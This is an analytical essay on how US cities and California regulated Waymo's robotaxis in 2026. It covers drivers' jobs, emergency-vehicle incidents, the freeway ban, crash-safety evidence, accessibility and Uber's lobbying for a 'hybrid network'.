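Waymo's supporters reply that the cars create jobs and strengthen the local economy. Robotaxis do need cleaners, technicians, depot workers and remote staff. But removing the driver saves a company money only if it pays these workers less per ride than the driver would have earned. Total pay still might not fall if lower fares led to many more trips. So far Waymo has limited its fleet and cannot meet demand in new cities, so the effect of very cheap robotaxi rides is hard to predict.

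Even if robotaxis put drivers' jobs at risk, a city can help drivers without banning robotaxis. A ban protects drivers but leaves passengers with higher fares and longer waits, much as New York's limit on taxis did after 1937. A fee on robotaxi trips could instead pay for training or income support, and it would spare drivers the kind of debt that ruined medallion owners who had relied on the limit being permanent. Drivers may reasonably doubt that the money would reach them, since New York's help for medallion owners came seven years after medallion prices began to fall and missed hundreds of people.

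### Emergency vehicles and road closures

San Diego passed its resolution after months of headlines about driverless taxis getting in the way of emergency crews (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). In Minneapolis, Wonsley listed similar incidents elsewhere, along with traffic jams and cars that passed stopped school buses. A human driver who blocks a fire engine can usually see the problem and move, but a firefighter blocked by a robotaxi may have to wait for the software or a remote worker to respond.

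California addressed part of this objection with new rules in 2026. Police can now cite driverless cars for traffic violations, and local officials can use geofencing, a digital boundary on a map, to keep the cars out of an area during an emergency, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026). A company that ignores such a zone can have its permit suspended or restricted, as California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* reports. Geofencing should help at a large fire that lasts for hours, but it will do much less for an ambulance that meets a stopped car two minutes after the call.

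Road works have caused Waymo more trouble with regulators. By June it had recalled almost 3,900 cars after some repeatedly drove into closed construction zones. Such a recall usually means changing the software rather than bringing in the cars. Waymo paused its freeway service and resumed it at the end of July, but the problem came back.

On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its cars there an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In San Francisco, another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo pointed out that the cars hit nothing at the construction site and nobody was hurt there.

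The order applied only to California, but Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere. It had offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second halt in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

People can use this episode to argue for or against leaving safety to the state. The state found a specific danger and stopped it quickly without closing the service on ordinary streets, which suggests that state regulation can work. But San Diego's officials had been told to leave safety to the state, which had allowed the cars back on freeways before the problem was fixed.

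### Are robotaxis safer than human drivers?

Waymo's main answer on safety is that its cars crash less often than people do. It publishes a running comparison, based on its driving in other cities, which speakers cited at the Minneapolis hearing. Its researchers published a detailed version in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covering 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. Compared with estimates for human drivers in the same places, Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 percent fewer that caused serious injuries.

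Differences that large are unlikely to come entirely from a flattering choice of comparison. There are good reasons to expect some advantage, since the software doesn't drink, text or fall asleep. But the evidence has limits that matter for these disputes:

- Waymo's own staff did the analysis. They used public crash reports, so others can check much of it, but they chose how to estimate the human crash rate. That is difficult because people don't report many minor crashes.
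- The study compares driving on ordinary streets and ends before Waymo opened freeways to the public in November 2025. It therefore can't answer the DMV's concern.
- Most of the driving was in places with little snow. Minneapolis and Boston have a lot of it.
- The study counts crashes. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine or drives into an empty construction zone may do harm, or come close to it, without ever appearing in the figures.

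Deaths are too rare for 56.7 million miles to show much about whether robotaxis kill fewer people than human drivers do. Americans have roughly 1.2 road deaths for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would average fewer than one over that distance. Even over 133 million miles, about a year of driving at Waymo's recent pace in California, human drivers would average only 1.6 deaths at the national rate, and they would have none about one time in five by chance.

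The results also apply only to Waymo. One speaker in Minneapolis said that her Tesla had tried to drive her into a 15-foot ditch during road works. Her privately owned car relied on her to take over, so her experience is weak evidence about Waymo, but it does show why "self-driving cars" shouldn't be treated as a single product. If a city admits Waymo because of its record, the same law may also admit companies with no comparable record.

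On balance, the evidence suggests that Waymo has a better injury record than human drivers in ordinary city driving. That makes a weak case for banning its cars there, and a stronger one for requiring each company to report its crashes and show how its cars behave around emergency crews before it expands.

### Traffic and profits

Cities were right to expect ride-hailing to add traffic in crowded centres, and robotaxis could do the same. Waymo's cars drove nearly half their Californian miles empty in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo could respond that human ride-hailing drivers also cruise without passengers, and that a fleet with one owner is easier to park when it isn't needed. Requiring human monitors or banning one company would do little about the traffic. A car takes up the same space with a monitor in it. A charge for driving on busy streets, like the one in Manhattan, would apply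 to both robotaxis and human drivers.

Elo-Rivera has also objected to where the money goes, telling ABC 10 News that he was fed up with huge international companies "extracting everyday people for every cent that we have". Uber is a global company too, but its drivers live in or near the cities they work in. When Uber took a 20 percent commission, $16 of a $20 fare went to the driver, who spent some of it on a car and fuel and much of the rest locally. Waymo collects the full $20 and spends some of it locally on wages, rent and electricity. The rest goes to cars, software and eventually profit.

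The objection is weaker if robotaxis are cheaper, because passengers can spend their savings in the same local shops. It also applies to many other things people buy. Still, cities care about more than fares, and a council has less reason to help a company that uses public streets and employs fewer local people.

### What residents and riders think

A 2025 poll by GrowSF suggested that two-thirds of San Francisco's residents supported self-driving cars like Waymo's, according to Sayers. GrowSF is a local political group that favours the technology, so a poll from a neutral source would be more persuasive. San Franciscans have also been able to try the service for years, so their support doesn't show what people in New York or Minneapolis think.

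Robotaxi use is better documented. Waymo said in March 2026 that it was providing 500,000 paid rides a week. Plenty of people like the cars enough to pay for them, but we can't tell from ridership how people who share the street with the cars feel about them, or whether riders would oppose protections for drivers.

Some disabled people have particularly strong reasons to want robotaxis, which have no driver to turn them away. Justin Salisbury, a blind resident of Minneapolis, told the council that ride-hailing drivers sometimes cancelled on him and that he wondered whether his disability was the reason. He had heard the same from other blind people, especially those with service animals.

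The San Diego Accessibility Advisory Board, which advises the city on disability, was more cautious. In *Ensuring Equitable and Accessible Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles in San Diego* (2026), it urged the city to make sure that Waymo did not worsen existing inequities for disabled and older people. These positions are compatible because a blind passenger gains from a car that can't refuse a guide dog, while someone in a wheelchair may need a ramp and a person to help. Lawmakers mostly neglected wheelchair users when they regulated ride-hailing, and councils that focus only on drivers' jobs could neglect them again.

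### Drivers change sides

Ride-hailing divided drivers. Taxi drivers opposed it, but it brought work to hundreds of thousands of other people, many of whom signed the petitions Uber sent them. Robotaxis threaten both groups' work, which gives them the same reason to object. Taxi and Uber drivers formed an alliance in New York before 2018, and similar alliances now exist in several cities.

| Group | Ride-hailing in the early 2010s | Robotaxis in 2026 |
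|---|---|---|
| Taxi owners | Opposed it | Oppose them, most effectively in New York |
| Uber and Lyft drivers | Many signed the companies' petitions | Many testify and rally against Waymo |
| Passengers | Wrote to officials by the thousand | Many use the service where it exists, but elsewhere few have tried it |
| Uber | Wanted separate, lighter rules | Wants rules that keep human drivers on the platform |

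The change also upsets the earlier pattern in which mayors who kept winning elections were more likely to ban UberX. Frey, in his third term, vetoed the restriction on robotaxis, while Mamdani, in his first year, has kept his distance from Waymo. Two mayors are too few to overturn a statistical result, but the explanation for that result was that a mayor in a close race would side with the newcomer because riders outnumbered taxi drivers. Where a robotaxi company has no riders yet and thousands of organised drivers oppose it, an ambitious politician has good reason to side with the drivers.

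### Uber's "hybrid network"

Uber has taken a position that partly suits drivers. In Washington and New Jersey, it has lobbied for what it calls a "hybrid network", which would require any company that runs robotaxis to offer human drivers on the same platform (Popa, 2026, *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app*). One New Jersey draft would have required people to drive 85 percent of trips for three years. In Washington, Uber fought the bill that would have let robotaxis operate without a safety driver.

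Uber has a reasonable practical case. Human drivers can fill a robotaxi fleet's gaps, including in bad weather, so a mixed service may be more dependable. Three years would also give drivers time to find other work. A city would still have drivers if a software fault forced every robotaxi off the road, and Waymo's sudden withdrawal from freeways shows that this could happen.

Waymo has strong grounds to object to the 85 percent rule, which would require 85 trips with human drivers for every 15 robotaxi trips. If a hundred robotaxis each made 24 trips a day, the company would need human drivers to make another 13,600. At 20 trips per driver, that would take 680 drivers working every day. Uber already has a network of that size in any large market, but Waymo has none and would have to build one or put its cars on Uber's app.

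The timing makes Uber's motives easy to suspect. Uber gave up developing its own self-driving car, and its product chief says it isn't competing to become an "L4 autonomy provider", a company that makes cars able to drive themselves within set areas. Instead, Uber expects to spend billions on its partners' vehicles. Waymo plans to leave Uber's app in Austin and Atlanta in 2028, and a hybrid rule would make leaving much harder.

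Uber has tried to use regulators against a rival before. In 2012 it asked California to shut Lyft down, shortly before offering a similar service itself. The hybrid rule also resembles the old minimum fleet sizes for taxi companies, which made it harder for small companies to enter the market.

Uber's lobbying gives drivers some benefit, but the two sides' interests match only for a while. Uber wants robotaxis to grow as long as passengers book them through its app, while drivers want to keep the trips themselves. The New Jersey draft would have reserved most trips for drivers for three years, but a quota on trips does not set what each trip pays. If a city mainly wants to protect drivers, a minimum pay rate and a fund for those who lose work would do so more directly, and neither would require Waymo to depend on Uber, its competitor.

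### Why Waymo doesn't launch first

Minneapolis has almost the kind of legal ambiguity that Uber used to look for. Some council members believe that nothing in current law stops a company from running driverless cars. State Senator Scott Dibble disagrees, because Minnesota's traffic laws are written for cars with a driver who can answer to the police. Lyft started carrying passengers in California in 2012 under a doubtful exemption for carpools, but Waymo has kept people behind the wheel in Minneapolis.

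Defying regulators would put Waymo's own cars and its permits in other states at risk, and a crash during an unauthorised launch would seriously damage its reputation. With this much to lose, Waymo obeyed California's order to stop using freeways and voluntarily stopped using them in three cities outside the state as well. Uber, by contrast, ignored two orders in 2010 and went on to raise money for new cities.

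Because Waymo waits for permission, it also lacks Uber's best political advantage, which was having local customers it could mobilize. When Washington's council considered a minimum price for Uber rides in 2012, the company had been operating there for more than six months and could email every customer. In November 2026, the council's committee could reject the robotaxi bill without taking away a service that people already used.
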